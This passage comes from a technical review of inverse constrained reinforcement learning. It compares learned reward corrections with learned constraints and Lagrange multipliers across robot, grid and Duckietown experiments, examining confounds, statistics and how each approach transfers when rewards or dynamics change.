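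A method designed to give the expert's behaviour zero cost can still learn a limit that 80% of the demonstrations break, because the percentages count trajectories, and one unsafe step makes a whole trajectory unsafe. If each unsafe trajectory has 10 unsafe steps out of 1,000, only 0.8% of the expert's steps are unsafe even when 80% of the trajectories are. A learner that spends half its time beyond the limit goes there far more often than the expert does, so the update still raises the cost there. The test would be much harder if the expert spent long periods beyond the limit.

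MECL's near-zero violation rate is also hard to reconcile with the benchmark, where MECL violated the same limit in 40% of test episodes after learning from clean demonstrations. Part of the difference may come from the choice of statistic. Hugessen and colleagues report the interquartile mean for this test, which with five runs roughly excludes the best and the worst. A method that failed completely in one of the five runs could still have a reported violation rate of zero. The interquartile mean suits comparisons of typical performance, but the worst run often matters most for a safety constraint.

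### Other differences between the methods

The most serious problem with the comparison is that the two sides used different algorithms to train the policy. IRL-Base and IRL-Plus use soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns repeatedly from up to a million stored steps. MECL and GACL use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns from recent data and then discards it. SAC usually learns more from a fixed number of simulator steps, so some of IRL-Plus's advantage over MECL could come from SAC rather than the multiplier.

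Two comparisons suggest that SAC is not the whole explanation. IRL-Base uses SAC and GACL uses PPO, yet their feasible rewards did not differ significantly. GACL and MECL both use PPO, and neither was better overall in the benchmark. But the methods in each pair also learn the cost differently, so these comparisons can't measure the effect of the multiplier either.

Hugessen and colleagues' unsuccessful SAC-based version of ICRL does not remove this confound, because they tested it under less favourable conditions. They trained all six settings for 3 million steps instead of 5 million and kept everything else the same as in their own method. They also looked for one ICRL setting that worked on all five tasks, but tuned the cost network's learning rate for IRL separately on each task. The rates for Ant and the pendulum, for example, differ by a factor of ten. Choosing the best of the six ICRL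 settings for each task would have matched the IRL tuning more closely.

A cleaner experiment would compare two versions of IRL-Plus that differ only in whether the inner loop has a multiplier. Both would use SAC, the same cost network, the squared penalty, separate critics and resets, and both could include the direct imitation step from Kim and colleagues' method. Any difference between their results would then be due to the multiplier.

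A small number of runs also limits the comparison. If a method stays safe in all five of its runs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its failure probability is still 45%. With 25 safe runs out of 25, the limit falls to 11%. Confidence intervals made by resampling only five runs also tend to be too narrow, because resampling cannot produce a failure that none of the runs contained.

For the same reason, "no significant difference" does not mean that two methods are equally good. Suppose one method violates the constraint in 5% of episodes and another in 15%. With five runs each, their confidence intervals could easily overlap, even though the second method violates the constraint three times as often. Showing that two methods are equally safe requires choosing the largest difference that is too small to matter, perhaps two percentage points, and collecting enough runs for the whole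 confidence interval of the difference to fall within that margin. Hugessen and colleagues do not attempt this. They claim only that some versions of IRL are competitive with ICRL, and say they cannot conclude that IRL is strictly better in all cases.

All five tasks also use the same simple type of constraint, a single limit on the robot's position that the experts never cross in the standard demonstrations. This is an easy case for a learned penalty, which applies at every step beyond the limit. None of the tasks has a positive budget that the expert uses up. In that setting, a fixed penalty can leave the agent indifferent between safe and unsafe policies. The experiments therefore support the reduction for simple hard constraints but provide almost no evidence about soft ones.

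### Keeping a lane

*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* tests a different comparison, between reward correction and methods that either learn the whole reward or learn nothing from the expert. The robot car drives in Duckietown, a miniature road environment, and should stay in the right-hand lane. There were four policies:

- Simple ICRL, which adds a learned term to a known reward for speed.
- Ordinary reinforcement learning on the speed reward alone.
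- Ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward that people had designed for the whole task.
- Full IRL, without the speed reward.

Each method had three seeds and 4 million training steps, followed by 50 test episodes. The tests measured distance travelled, share of time in the correct lane, and how far the car's heading deviated from the lane's direction. One set of policies was trained and tested on a small loop. Another was trained on a mixture of two small loops and a large one, and was tested on the large one.

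The policies trained with full IRL and the human-designed reward mostly failed. They spent much of their time in the correct lane, largely because they made so little progress. The human-designed reward apparently penalized leaving the lane so heavily that driving was no longer worthwhile. The speed-only and Simple ICRL policies, which both used the speed reward, drove well but left the lane more often. Simple ICRL stayed in the lane considerably longer than the speed-only policy. In a recorded example on the small loop, the speed-only car changed lanes at the start, while the Simple ICRL car stayed on the right.

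The test had no ICRL baseline, so it shows the value of keeping a known reward but not the value of dropping the multiplier. Full IRL had to infer from the demonstrations both that the car should move and that it should keep right, and it mostly failed to learn that the car should move. Simple ICRL only had to learn that the car should keep right.

An ICRL baseline would have been especially informative here, because Simple ICRL's car still spent more time out of the lane than the two policies that barely moved. A Lagrangian method might have enforced the lane constraint more strictly by raising its multiplier, but it might also have stopped the car from driving, as the human-designed reward did.

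### Results from the reduction's critics

Yue and colleagues found that reward correction learned faster in the original environment. This result is more persuasive because they argue that reward correction is the less safe choice in a new environment.

The first experiment uses four 7-by-7 grids with different arrangements of forbidden cells. The agent can move in eight directions and moves at random with 5% probability. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, entering a forbidden cell incurs a cost of 1, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. Over three seeds, the rewards and costs of the reward-correction policy settled sooner than those of the ICRL policy in all four grids.

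This comparison avoids the main confound in the robot experiments, the differences between SAC and PPO, because both methods sample every state and action equally often and work with explicit tables. The result agrees with Yue and colleagues' sample bounds. It shows that the theoretical difference can appear in practice, though four small grids aren't enough to establish how general the pattern is.

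The second experiment ran the Half-Cheetah task for 1.6 million steps, again with three seeds. Reward correction reached a zero violation rate sooner than ICRL and earned a substantial feasible reward. Yue and colleagues used IRL-Base, the weaker of Hugessen and colleagues' two main versions, so the full method might have done even better.

However, this experiment probably has the same confound as the original study. Yue and colleagues adapted code from Hugessen and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues, and kept most of the original settings. If they also kept the original policy learners, they again trained reward correction with SAC and ICRL with PPO. Training was also less than a third as long as in the original, so the results are better evidence of early progress than of final performance.

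### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent papers often include a baseline labelled IRL, and it often does badly. These results are weak evidence about the reduction unless the baseline uses the known reward.

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) studies rules that depend on the order of events. In one navigation task, the agent must always avoid red regions and must avoid blue ones until it has reached a green one. The method searches for a logical formula that every demonstration satisfies and the learner's earlier trajectories violate. It then trains a policy to obey the formula, using SAC with a Lagrange multiplier.

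Cho and colleagues use three constraint learners as baselines: ICRL, Kim and colleagues' method, and TCL, which decomposes a reward to find the constraint. The other two baselines are hierarchical versions of imitation learning and IRL. These did not receive the known reward, but Cho and colleagues gave them extra reward-related features to make the reward easier to learn. TCL is the closest baseline to reward correction, and the comparison does not include Hugessen and colleagues' method.

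ILCL had the lowest violation rate in all four training environments. In the task with red, blue and green regions, its highest violation rate was 32.5%, far below that of the best baseline, the hierarchical IRL method. In a task where a roller has to press on a surface between two points, the same IRL method violated the rule in 21% of episodes, less often than the other baselines, but it earned little reward because it had not learned the task well. In two of the tasks, ICRL and the method from Kim and colleagues earned high rewards by largely ignoring the constraint.

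The constraint learners failed here mainly because they assign a cost to each state and action separately. Entering the blue region should have a cost only before the agent reaches green, and a fixed cost cannot represent that. A reward correction of the same form would fail for the same reason. Cho and colleagues solve this by adding a record of past events to the agent's state. With that record, a fixed penalty for entering blue too early could also express the rule. ILCL's advantage therefore comes from how it represents the constraint, and the experiment does not test whether it needs a multiplier.

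Zhang and colleagues compare methods that learn from existing recordings without exploration. Their main baseline is ICSDICE, the offline constraint learner. The other two are SMODICE, which imitates the expert by matching how often it visits each state, and IQ-Learn, an imitation method derived from IRL. They use IQ-Learn in its standard form, which does not use the known reward. Their main results include no method that adds a learned correction to that reward.

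The experiments used five simulated robots with ten seeds each and counted the unsafe steps in episodes of 1,000 steps. On the Ant task with a position limit, the new method earned a reward of 2,449 with 15 unsafe steps on average, ICSDICE earned 2,265 with 82, and IQ-Learn earned 258 with 145. Across the five tasks, the new method took 35% to 97% fewer unsafe steps than ICSDICE. It learned the constraint from 50,000 expert steps alone, while the baselines also had 200,000 steps from worse policies.

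IQ-Learn's poor results resemble those of full IRL in Duckietown. In one maze, it spent 0.1% of its time in forbidden areas but reached the goal from just 5 of 20 starting points. Since IQ-Learn does not use the known reward, its failure is not evidence that reward correction would fail offline. Hugessen and colleagues proposed an offline version of reward correction but did not test it, so how well it would perform remains unclear.

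Zhang and colleagues also check a learned constraint directly against the true one, which the earlier comparisons mostly do not do. They specified that the constraint was a minimum position and had the algorithms estimate its value, which was −3. On Half-Cheetah, their method estimated −2.98 and ICSDICE estimated −1.23. On Ant, the estimates were −2.05 and −3.99, respectively. A limit of −3.99 would let the robot enter the forbidden area. A limit of −2.05 would only restrict the robot more than necessary, an error that violation rates alone would not reveal.

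Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, propose a method called SafeQIL that is closer to reward correction than its name suggests (the letters QI stand for Q-learning and inverse). It does not learn a cost function or a multiplier. Instead, it estimates the probability I(s) that a state belongs to the expert's usual range, and trains a policy on

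$$R(s,a)=I(s)\,r(s,a)+\big(1-I(s)\big)\,r_s(s),$$

where r is the known reward and r_s is a safety reward that is zero or negative. This is the known reward plus a correction of (1 − I)(r_s − r). In familiar states the correction is close to zero, and in unfamiliar ones it replaces the reward with a penalty.

Papadopoulos and Vouros designed SafeQIL to fix two problems with the likelihood used in ICRL. That likelihood multiplies the estimated safety of every step in a trajectory, so one unfamiliar step can make the whole trajectory look unsafe and leave the agent too cautious. An uncertain step can also look acceptable if its reward is high enough. A step with an estimated safety of 0.5 halves the trajectory's weight, but 0.69 of extra reward cancels this out. SafeQIL therefore judges steps individually and discourages the estimated value of an unfamiliar action from exceeding that of the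 closest demonstrated one.

The reported results are favourable against imitation and ICRL algorithms. If they hold up, they would be further evidence that an algorithm can learn to act safely without a Lagrange multiplier. They would not show that removing the multiplier caused the improvement, because the method also limits the value of unfamiliar actions, which a Lagrangian method could do too.

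## What a learned constraint adds when the reward changes

A penalty that is large enough under one reward can be too small under another. In the toy problem, a penalty of 1.5 at X reduces the shortcut's value from 10 to 8.5, so the agent takes the detour, which is worth 9. If a new reward makes the detour worth only 8, the agent takes the shortcut through X, which is still worth 8.5. An agent with a ban on X would compare 8 with 5 and still take the detour.

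Liu and colleagues give a general version of this example in their survey, with a penalty of 1 + η and a detour whose value falls to 9 − 2η. The numbers above use η = 0.5. The example works for any positive η up to the point where the third route matters, so a correction that barely outweighs the shortcut's advantage can fail after a very small change in the reward.

### Outbidding a penalty

The penalty keeps the agent out of X as long as it exceeds the gap in reward between the best route through X and the best route that avoids X. The gap is 1 in the original problem, so a penalty of 1.5 exceeds it by 0.5. If a new reward widens the gap beyond 1.5, the agent takes the shortcut through X despite the penalty.

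| New reward | Shortcut, detour, third route | Shortcut after the penalty | Choice with the penalty | Choice with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10, 9, 5 | 8.5 | Detour | Detour |
| The detour loses 1 | 10, 8, 5 | 8.5 | Shortcut | Detour |
| The shortcut gains 1 | 11, 9, 5 | 9.5 | Shortcut | Detour |
| Every route gains 2 | 12, 11, 7 | 10.5 | Detour | Detour |
| Every reward halves | 5, 4.5, 2.5 | 3.5 | Detour | Detour |
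| Every reward doubles | 20, 18, 10 | 18.5 | Shortcut | Detour |

The last row is the most surprising, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number normally doesn't change which policy is best. That remains true under a ban, since the return of every permitted policy doubles. The penalty fails because it stays at 1.5 while the gap doubles to 2.

Whether the agent should take the shortcut in these cases depends on why the expert avoided X. If X is a toll bridge that charges 1.5, an expert would also start using it once the detour fell to 8, as the penalty predicts. If X is a bridge with a lion on it, the ban is right. Liu and colleagues describe constraints and penalties as different inductive biases, or assumptions about how to generalize from the data to new cases. Both fit the demonstrations, so to argue for a ban, one has to know that the expert was obeying a prohibition.

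One remedy is a very large penalty. Yue and colleagues assume that every reward lies between 0 and some maximum R_max, so no policy can earn more than R_max/(1 − γ) in total. A penalty above that amount would deter the agent under any allowed reward, if the agent always has an unpenalised alternative and the correction contains no bonuses. With a maximum reward of 20 and γ = 0.7, a penalty of 67 is enough. Such corrections are valid, and the outbidding argument does not apply to them.

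Learning algorithms are unlikely to find large penalties, however, because the cost update stops raising the penalty once the learner stops taking the shortcut. With an entropy bonus, the learner still tries the shortcut occasionally and the penalty keeps growing, but its final size then depends on how long training lasts. Multiplying the learned penalty by 50 would also multiply any small errors in it, and someone would have to choose that factor by hand.

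### A 20% increase in the reward

The small grid of Yue and colleagues, with its goal reward of 10 and discount factor of 0.7, shows how little the reward has to change. A correction of −3 on the forbidden cell makes the agent step right around it, as the expert does. For a general goal reward R, the corrected values of the two relevant actions at the cell before it are

$$Q(\text{up})=0.49R-3,\qquad Q(\text{right})=0.2401R.$$

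At R = 10, going up through the forbidden cell is worth 1.9 and going right to avoid it is worth 2.4, so the agent goes right. The two values are equal at R = 3/0.2499, or about 12, so raising the reward from 10 by slightly more than 20% makes the agent enter the forbidden cell.

The 20% figure comes from the size of the correction, which is 3, about 20% more than the smallest correction that works at R = 10 (about 2.5). The smallest correction grows in proportion to R, so a correction 20% larger than necessary still works if the reward rises by 20%, and one twice as large as necessary still works if the reward doubles.

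In their calculation, Yue and colleagues double the reward to 20 and add random movement in four cells. Going up is then worth 6.8 and going right about 4.0. Doubling the reward alone is enough to cause the failure, because going up is still worth 6.8 and going right only 4.8.

Their Theorem 5.3 states the general condition. If the dynamics and the policy for later steps stay the same, it simplifies considerably, because values are linear in the reward. Write a_E for the expert's action, a_C for the forbidden one, and r′ for the new reward. The forbidden action overtakes the expert's when

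$$Q^{r'-r}(s,a_C)-Q^{r'-r}(s,a_E)\;>\;Q^{r+\Delta r}(s,a_E)-Q^{r+\Delta r}(s,a_C).$$

The right side is the margin by which the expert's action wins under the original corrected reward. The left side is how much more the forbidden action gains from the change in the reward. On the grid the margin is 0.501, and raising R from 10 to 12.1 gives the forbidden action an extra 0.525. (The agent takes the forbidden action only if it also beats every other available action.)

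### What a hard constraint guarantees

By Lemma 5.2 of Yue and colleagues, under a hard constraint, any valid cost function learned in the source environment will keep the agent from taking certain forbidden actions in the target. These are the forbidden actions that yield more reward than the expert's behaviour in the source and more than a safe expert's behaviour in the target. The learned cost of such an action is positive, and with a budget of zero, any positive cost, however small, rules the action out whatever the new reward is.

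The lemma therefore holds for every valid cost, whereas a correction is safe only if it is large enough. However, the lemma covers only actions that were already tempting under the old reward, and it assumes the agent enforces the budget exactly.

For soft constraints, Yue and colleagues argue that a cost function still transfers better than a correction, because a policy's expected cost depends on the dynamics and the policy, while its corrected return also depends on the reward. They are right about this dependence, but a new reward can still change which policy the agent chooses. Their formal guarantee for soft constraints requires that the dynamics stay the same and that the policies that were optimal in the source remain optimal in the target, which excludes most of the interesting changes in reward.

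Suppose the correction is exactly −λc, where c is the cost ICRL would have learned and λ is its multiplier in the source. After transfer to a new reward r′, the agent with the correction maximises r′ − λc, while the agent with the constraint maximises r′ − λ′c, where λ′ is a new multiplier it finds under r′. If only the reward changes, the constraint's only advantage is that the agent can choose the multiplier again.

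### Tests with larger rewards

Yue and colleagues report three experiments in which the reward increases between source and target. In each, they add the same correction to the new reward and reuse the cost function as a constraint.

| Environment | Change in reward | Other changes | With the correction | With the cost function | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grid, soft constraint | Goal reward rises from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2 | None | Safe up to 1.4, unsafe from 1.6 | Safe throughout | Not reported |
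| Four grids, hard constraint | Goal reward rises from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15 | Random moves rise from 5% to 10% | Unsafe | Cost falls to zero, reward approaches the expert's | 3 |
| Half-Cheetah | All rewards rise by 10% | Noise in every observation | Violations continue | Safer | 3 |

The first experiment is the cleanest because only the reward changes. The correction works for reward increases of up to 40% but has failed by 60%, which closely matches the outbidding argument.

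The experiment is a weak test of soft constraints, though. The budget is 0.015, and a visit to a forbidden cell counts as 1 against the budget, discounted by a factor of 0.7 per step. A visit that was certain to happen would fit within the budget only at the twelfth step or later, since 0.7¹² is about 0.014. The goal is six diagonal moves from the start, so the budget covers little more than accidental slips. In practice this constraint is nearly hard, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the expert regularly used up a substantial budget.

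The random moves and the reward both change across the four grids, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Yue and colleagues do not explain why the goal reward rises to 2 in one grid and 15 in another. The reward probably has to rise more where the learned correction outweighs the original gain from breaking the constraint by a larger margin.

The Half-Cheetah result is harder to interpret because either the reward increase or the noise could have caused the failure. A 10% increase in reward should cause a failure only if the correction was less than 10% larger than necessary. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a robot at −2.95 can appear to be at −3.05, on the other side of the limit at −3. The correction came from IRL-Base, which rescales rewards by their running mean and variance. If Yue and colleagues kept that step when they trained the robot in the target environment,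 it would have cancelled the 10% increase, and the reward could not have caused the failure. Changing the reward and the noise separately would show whether either one caused it.

All three experiments are also limited because they change the reward only by rescaling it. In the grids, the goal is the only source of reward, so raising its value multiplies the whole reward function by a constant. The Half-Cheetah rewards are multiplied by 1.1. Without the other changes, the constrained problem in the target would have had the same solutions as the one in the source. The experiments therefore confirm that corrections are sensitive to the scale of the reward, which is a practical risk because people often rescale rewards for convenience. However, someone who knew that the reward had doubled could have doubled the correction too, and the experiments do not test a new reward that sends the agent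 somewhere else.

### Refitting the multiplier

To handle transfer, Hugessen and colleagues propose learning the cost function without a multiplier, then treating it as a constraint in the new task and finding a new multiplier there. They argue that this loses nothing, because their learned function is the same as one from ICRL up to a constant factor. Their paper includes no transfer experiment, but the argument is simple enough to check by hand.

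In the toy problem, the learned function is 1.5 at X and zero elsewhere, and the new reward makes the detour worth 8. Suppose the agent starts with a multiplier of 1 and a step size of 0.3. It takes the shortcut, which raises the multiplier by 0.3 × 1.5, to 1.45. The penalty is then about 2.2, which reduces the shortcut's value to 7.8, so the agent returns to the detour. In the grid of Yue and colleagues with a goal reward of 20, the old correction of 3 is large enough when the multiplier is above 1.67.

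Refitting brings back the search for a multiplier that the simplified method removed, but the agent has to search only once for each new reward, instead of after every change to the cost function during learning. An agent that reuses a cost from ICRL also has to search once for each new reward. During the search, the agent has to go through X to discover that the multiplier is too low, so the search should take place in a simulator.

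The reply depends on which correction the algorithm learned. Each function below is a valid correction under the original reward of 10, 9 and 5. The last column shows what happens if the agent reuses that function as a constraint when the detour is worth 8.

| Learned cost of shortcut, detour, third route | Budget | What the constraint allows | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 0, 0 | 0 | The detour and the third route | Detour |
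| 1.5, 0, 3 | 0 | Only the detour | Detour |
| 0.6, −0.6, 0 | 0 | The shortcut as often as the detour | Each half the time |
| 10, 9, 5 | 9, the expert's own cost | Four trips by the shortcut for each trip by the third route | 80% shortcut, 20% third route |

In the third row, the detour has a negative cost, so each trip by the detour offsets the cost of a trip through X. In the fourth row, the function cancels the original reward, and the agent can offset the shortcut's high cost with the third route's low cost. Both constraints therefore allow frequent violations. The constraint in the second row is safe, but it would keep the agent off the third route even if that route were permitted and a new reward made it worth 12.

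For a hard constraint, the reply therefore works if the learned function is positive on all forbidden behaviour and zero on all permitted behaviour. The squared penalty and leaky output used by Hugessen and colleagues push the function towards these conditions without guaranteeing them. Small errors can matter in long episodes. An output of −0.01 per step adds up to −10 over 1,000 steps, which would offset six forbidden steps with an output of 1.5 each. An output of +0.01 per step would make a budget of zero impossible to meet, so the multiplier would rise without limit. Rounding near-zero outputs to zero before reusing the function would prevent both problems.

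A new reward may also send the agent through permitted places the expert had no reason to visit, where the squared penalty does not apply.

### Recovering the cost from the correction

Liu and colleagues raise a different objection in their survey. Subtracting the known reward from the corrected one leaves λc, and recovering the constraint c from this product requires the optimal multiplier λ. Finding that multiplier is equivalent to solving the original constrained problem. They therefore doubt that this method is simpler than learning the constraint directly, but they consider it worth investigating.

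A hard constraint doesn't require separating c from λ. A cost of 1 at X forbids the same routes as a cost of 1.5, so λc can serve as the cost function whatever λ was.

A soft constraint also needs a budget in the same units as the learned function. Suppose the shortcut is worth 12 and the detour 9, the true cost at X is 1, the true budget is 0.5, and the expert takes the shortcut on half of all trips. A learned penalty must be 3 to make the two routes equally good. With that penalty as the cost and the original budget of 0.5, the agent could take the shortcut on only one trip in six.

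The demonstrations provide the missing conversion. The expert's average learned cost is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and with that as the budget, the agent may again take the shortcut half the time. This works in general because, for any positive λ,

$$J(\pi,\lambda c)\le J(\pi_E,\lambda c)\quad\text{exactly when}\quad J(\pi,c)\le J(\pi_E,c).$$

Kim and colleagues use the expert's own cost as the budget when they learn constraints, so the objection applies mainly when the budget comes from outside the data. If a regulator allowed violations on 20% of trips, for example, someone would have to convert that limit into the units of the learned function. The expert's cost is also too strict a budget if the expert stayed below the true budget.

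### Two questions in one comparison

The experiments of Yue and colleagues do not test the refitting reply, because they simultaneously change how the algorithm learns the function and how the new agent uses it. The new agent uses the function as a fixed penalty if it was learned without a multiplier, and as a constraint if it was learned with one. Yue and colleagues' formal definition of transfer for cost functions also includes a multiplier that is optimal in the target environment, and the correction has no equivalent multiplier.

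A comparison of all four combinations would separate the two questions. These are its results in the toy problem when the detour falls to 8, if both methods stop at a total penalty of 1.2:

| How the algorithm learned the function | Reused as a fixed penalty | Reused as a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Without a multiplier: 1.2 at X | Shortcut, by 8.8 to 8 | Detour |
| With a multiplier: a cost of 1 at X and λ = 1.2 | Shortcut, by 8.8 to 8 | Detour |

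How the algorithm learned the function makes no difference here. With its multiplier frozen at its old value, ICRL's agent would be just as unsafe as the agent with the correction. The learning method could matter with neural networks, because an extra level of optimisation might produce a cost function that covers the forbidden region either more or less accurately, but only an experiment can determine whether it does.

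Such an experiment should use the same demonstrations, cost network, regulariser and policy learner in all four conditions and change only the reward, first by rescaling it and then by giving the agent a different goal. It should also record how far each penalty exceeded the minimum needed in the source, since that margin predicts when a fixed penalty will fail. If both functions were safe as constraints and unsafe as penalties, Hugessen and colleagues would be right about transfer. If the function learned without a multiplier were unsafe even as a constraint, Yue and colleagues would have found a problem with the simplified method itself.

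The four grids give some reason to expect that the size of the learned term and how it is used matter most. Judging by the colour scales of the plots, the learned corrections reached only about −0.4, while the largest learned costs ranged from about 2.5 to about 15 across the grids. In the first grid, where the target reward was only 2, subtracting the largest learned costs from the reward would probably have deterred the agent as well.

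The listed settings also cap a quantity named "nu", which is listed next to the penalty's starting value and learning rate, at 1. If nu is the multiplier, as seems likely, the agent with the cost function also faced a finite penalty, no larger than the learned cost. Its safety would then have come from large costs rather than from an absolute prohibition.

### Earlier transfers to new agents

Two earlier studies compared ways of learning the function and reused every learned function as a constraint. Both transferred functions learned from the four-legged Ant robot to two other agents, one of which had a new reward.

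Anwar and colleagues designed these tests. The first new agent is a simple Point robot that earns reward for moving counterclockwise in a circle 10 units from the origin. About 40% of that circle lies beyond the limit at x = −3, so the constraint rules out much of what the new reward encourages. Because this robot's body differs from the original agent's, the researchers trained the constraint network for this test on the x and y coordinates alone. The second new agent is an Ant with two disabled legs.

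Over five seeds, only the agents with the constraint from ICRL matched the expert's reward. Agents with functions from the two baselines never violated the constraint, but they earned less than an agent that ignored it, which itself earned little because an episode ended at the first violation. Anwar and colleagues concluded that both baselines had forbidden too much.

This is a partial test of the refitting reply, because the GAIL baseline learned its function without a multiplier. But its failure is not strong evidence against the reply, since the other baseline had a multiplier and failed in the same way. Both baselines use a classifier whose output approaches 0.5 as the learner comes to behave like the expert, so even safe behaviour is given a cost of 0.5. Such a function would make a poor constraint however the algorithm had trained its policy.

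In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) repeated both transfers with ten seeds. They compared their method with that of Anwar and colleagues, a GAIL baseline, and a variational version of ICRL that represents uncertainty about whether an action is permitted. All the new agents used a Lagrangian method to maximise their reward under the transferred cost.

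Their own method did slightly better than Anwar and colleagues' method, and both did much better than the other two, with higher rewards and fewer violations. The four methods had performed about equally well on the original Ant task, so good performance there did not predict good transfer.

Baert and colleagues conclude from their experiments that IRL is unsuitable for learning constraints. But their only IRL baseline is the one based on GAIL, and the variational method also transferred badly even though it learns constraints. The GAIL baseline also failed differently in the two studies. It never violated the constraint in Anwar and colleagues' experiments, but often did in Baert and colleagues'. This may be because the classifier stops receiving examples from the forbidden region once the learner stops entering it, so its output there could drift in either direction.

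The method that transferred best is itself very close to the reduction that Hugessen and colleagues later proposed. Baert and colleagues define the learned cost as a weighted sum of features, λ · φ(s, a), where a neural network produces the features φ and all weights and features are non-negative. Their algorithm has two levels:

1. With the weights and features fixed, it trains a policy on the known reward minus λ · φ, with an entropy bonus.
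2. It then updates the weights and the feature network together, raising the cost of whatever the learner does more than the expert.

Baert and colleagues describe the weights as Lagrange multipliers, but the weights are part of the learned cost, and the method does not search for a separate multiplier after each change to that cost. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number gives another allowed cost, which is the condition the equivalence theorem requires. In the terms of the later dispute, this is reward correction with a non-negative penalty. Baert and colleagues then reused the learned cost as a constraint with a new multiplier.

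When transferred to an agent with a different body and reward, a function learned in two levels did at least as well as one learned in three. This is the best evidence available here for the refitting reply. It doesn't isolate the effect of the multiplier, because the methods also differ in their cost networks, training objectives and use of pretraining. Neither study reused the functions as fixed penalties, so neither provides the other half of the four-way comparison.

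### Rules that never affected the expert

Refitting the multiplier cannot help if the learned cost is zero where it should be positive. Suppose the third route in the toy problem passes through a second forbidden cell, Y. The route is worth only 5, so the expert would have avoided it anyway. Both methods can fit the expert's behaviour perfectly with a cost at X and none at Y. If a new reward makes the third route worth 12, the agent will go through Y whatever the multiplier is, because the learned cost there is zero.

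Lemma 5.2 covers only actions that were tempting under both the old and the new reward. A change in the reward is therefore most dangerous when it makes an action tempting for the first time. A learned constraint offers no more protection against such an action than a learned correction does.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an expert who walks around a row of forbidden cells in the middle of a grid. The same path would also be consistent with forbidden rows at the top and bottom, which would hardly affect it. Methods that look for the smallest set of constraints leave those rows out, so they in effect assume that places the expert had no reason to visit are safe.

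The opposite approach is to forbid everything the expert did not do. Yue and colleagues call this a trivial way to ensure safety, because it can prevent the agent from finding the best permitted policy. If the third route were safe, an agent that treated it as forbidden would take the detour and earn a reward of 9 instead of 12.

Baert and colleagues argue that ICRL can distinguish forbidden states from states that the expert avoided because their reward was low. It can do so only when the forbidden states would have given a high reward. To learn whether Y is forbidden, the agent would need other information, such as demonstrations from an expert whose reward for the third route was 12.

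## What a learned constraint adds when the dynamics or the task change

A fixed penalty can fail even when every reward stays the same. In the toy problem, a penalty of 1.2 at X makes the shortcut worth 8.8, slightly less than the detour's 9. Suppose that in a new environment the detour floods on one trip in ten, and the agent earns nothing on those trips. The detour is now worth 8.1 on average, so the agent takes the shortcut through X. Flooding on slightly more than 2% of trips would be enough to make it switch. With a ban on X, the agent would still take the detour, because 8.1 is more than the third route's 5.

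### Three shifts for a correction, two for a cost

Yue and colleagues separate the ways in which a transfer can affect a correction. Let Q be the expected total of r + Δr after an action, if the expert acts from then on. Primes mark the reward, the transition probabilities P and the safe expert's policy in the target environment. The change in Q is then

$$Q'-Q=M\Big[\underbrace{(r'-r)}_{\text{reward}}+\underbrace{\gamma(P'-P)\pi_E'\,Q}_{\text{dynamics}}+\underbrace{\gamma P(\pi_E'-\pi_E)\,Q}_{\text{expert's policy}}\Big],$$

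where M adds up the bracketed terms over the current step and all later ones in the target, with discounting. For the expected total Q_c of a learned cost, the same calculation gives

$$Q_c'-Q_c=M\Big[\gamma(P'-P)\pi_E'\,Q_c+\gamma P(\pi_E'-\pi_E)\,Q_c\Big].$$

The reward term is missing because the cost function does not contain the reward, so a learned constraint removes one of the three sources of failure.

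The decomposition is exact. Like a cost, a correction Δr is a fixed function, so its long-run total changes only with the dynamics and the policy. The missing reward term comes from r, which the agent weighs against Δr. A cost differs from a penalty because the agent compares the cost with a fixed budget and the penalty with rewards that may have changed.

The two remaining shifts do little harm to a hard constraint that forbids the behaviour it should, because any positive cost exceeds a budget of zero, however rarely the agent incurs it. The size of the cost matters for a soft constraint, and new dynamics can make a learned cost too small.

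### When a learned cost becomes too small

Yue and colleagues give an example on their small grid, where the discount factor is 0.7 and the short path enters a costly cell after two moves. The true cost of that cell is 1 and the budget is 0.8 × 0.7². (The paper prints the exponent as −2, which would make a later cost count for more than an immediate one. It should be +2. The mistake does not affect the conclusion, because the same factor multiplies the budget and every cost.)

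The expert always avoids the short path. A learned cost of 0.85 is as consistent with this behavior as the true cost, since both exceed the budget. In the target environment, the move into the costly cell succeeds only 90% of the time, and otherwise the agent slips into the safe cell on the right.

| | Move always succeeds | Move succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.392 | 0.392 |
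| Short path at the true cost of 1 | 0.490, forbidden | 0.441, forbidden |
| Short path at the learned cost of 0.85 | 0.417, forbidden | 0.375, allowed |

Any learned cost between 0.8 and about 0.89 would fail in the same way. With a learned cost of 0.85, a 6% chance of slipping is enough to allow the short path, whereas the true cost allows it only when that chance is at least 20%.

A reward correction would still make the agent go right after this change. With a goal reward of 10 and a correction of −3 on the costly cell, going up was worth 1.9 in the source and going right 2.4. An agent that slips lands where it would have gone by moving right, so going up is now worth 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 2.4 = 1.95, still less than 2.4. The same is true of any correction that made going right strictly better in the source. Yue and colleagues do not make this comparison, and none of their experiments changes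 only the dynamics. A penalty fails when the detour is flooded and a soft constraint fails when the move is slippery, so neither is always safer when the dynamics change.

The failure also depends on the budget coming from outside the demonstrations. Because the expert never enters the costly cell, the demonstrations show only that the cell's cost is above 0.8. Kim and colleagues would instead set the budget to the expert's own cost, which is zero here, so any positive cost for the cell would rule out the short path in both environments. This is safe but too strict, since the true budget allows the short path on 80% of trips in the source environment. If the expert did take the short path on 80% of trips, a budget set this way would be proportional to the learned cost, and the error in the cost would cancel out.

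### How much a transferred cost can distort behaviour

A transferred constraint can also forbid too much. Theorem 5.7 of Yue and colleagues concerns this second kind of failure. It considers a target expert who obeys the true constraint, and bounds how far that expert falls short of the best policy under the learned cost. If the shortfall is small, the learned cost does not penalise good behaviour much. The theorem assumes that the true constraint is the same in both environments, that the agent has an entropy bonus, and that every policy visits every safe state with at least some minimum frequency. The shortfall is then at most

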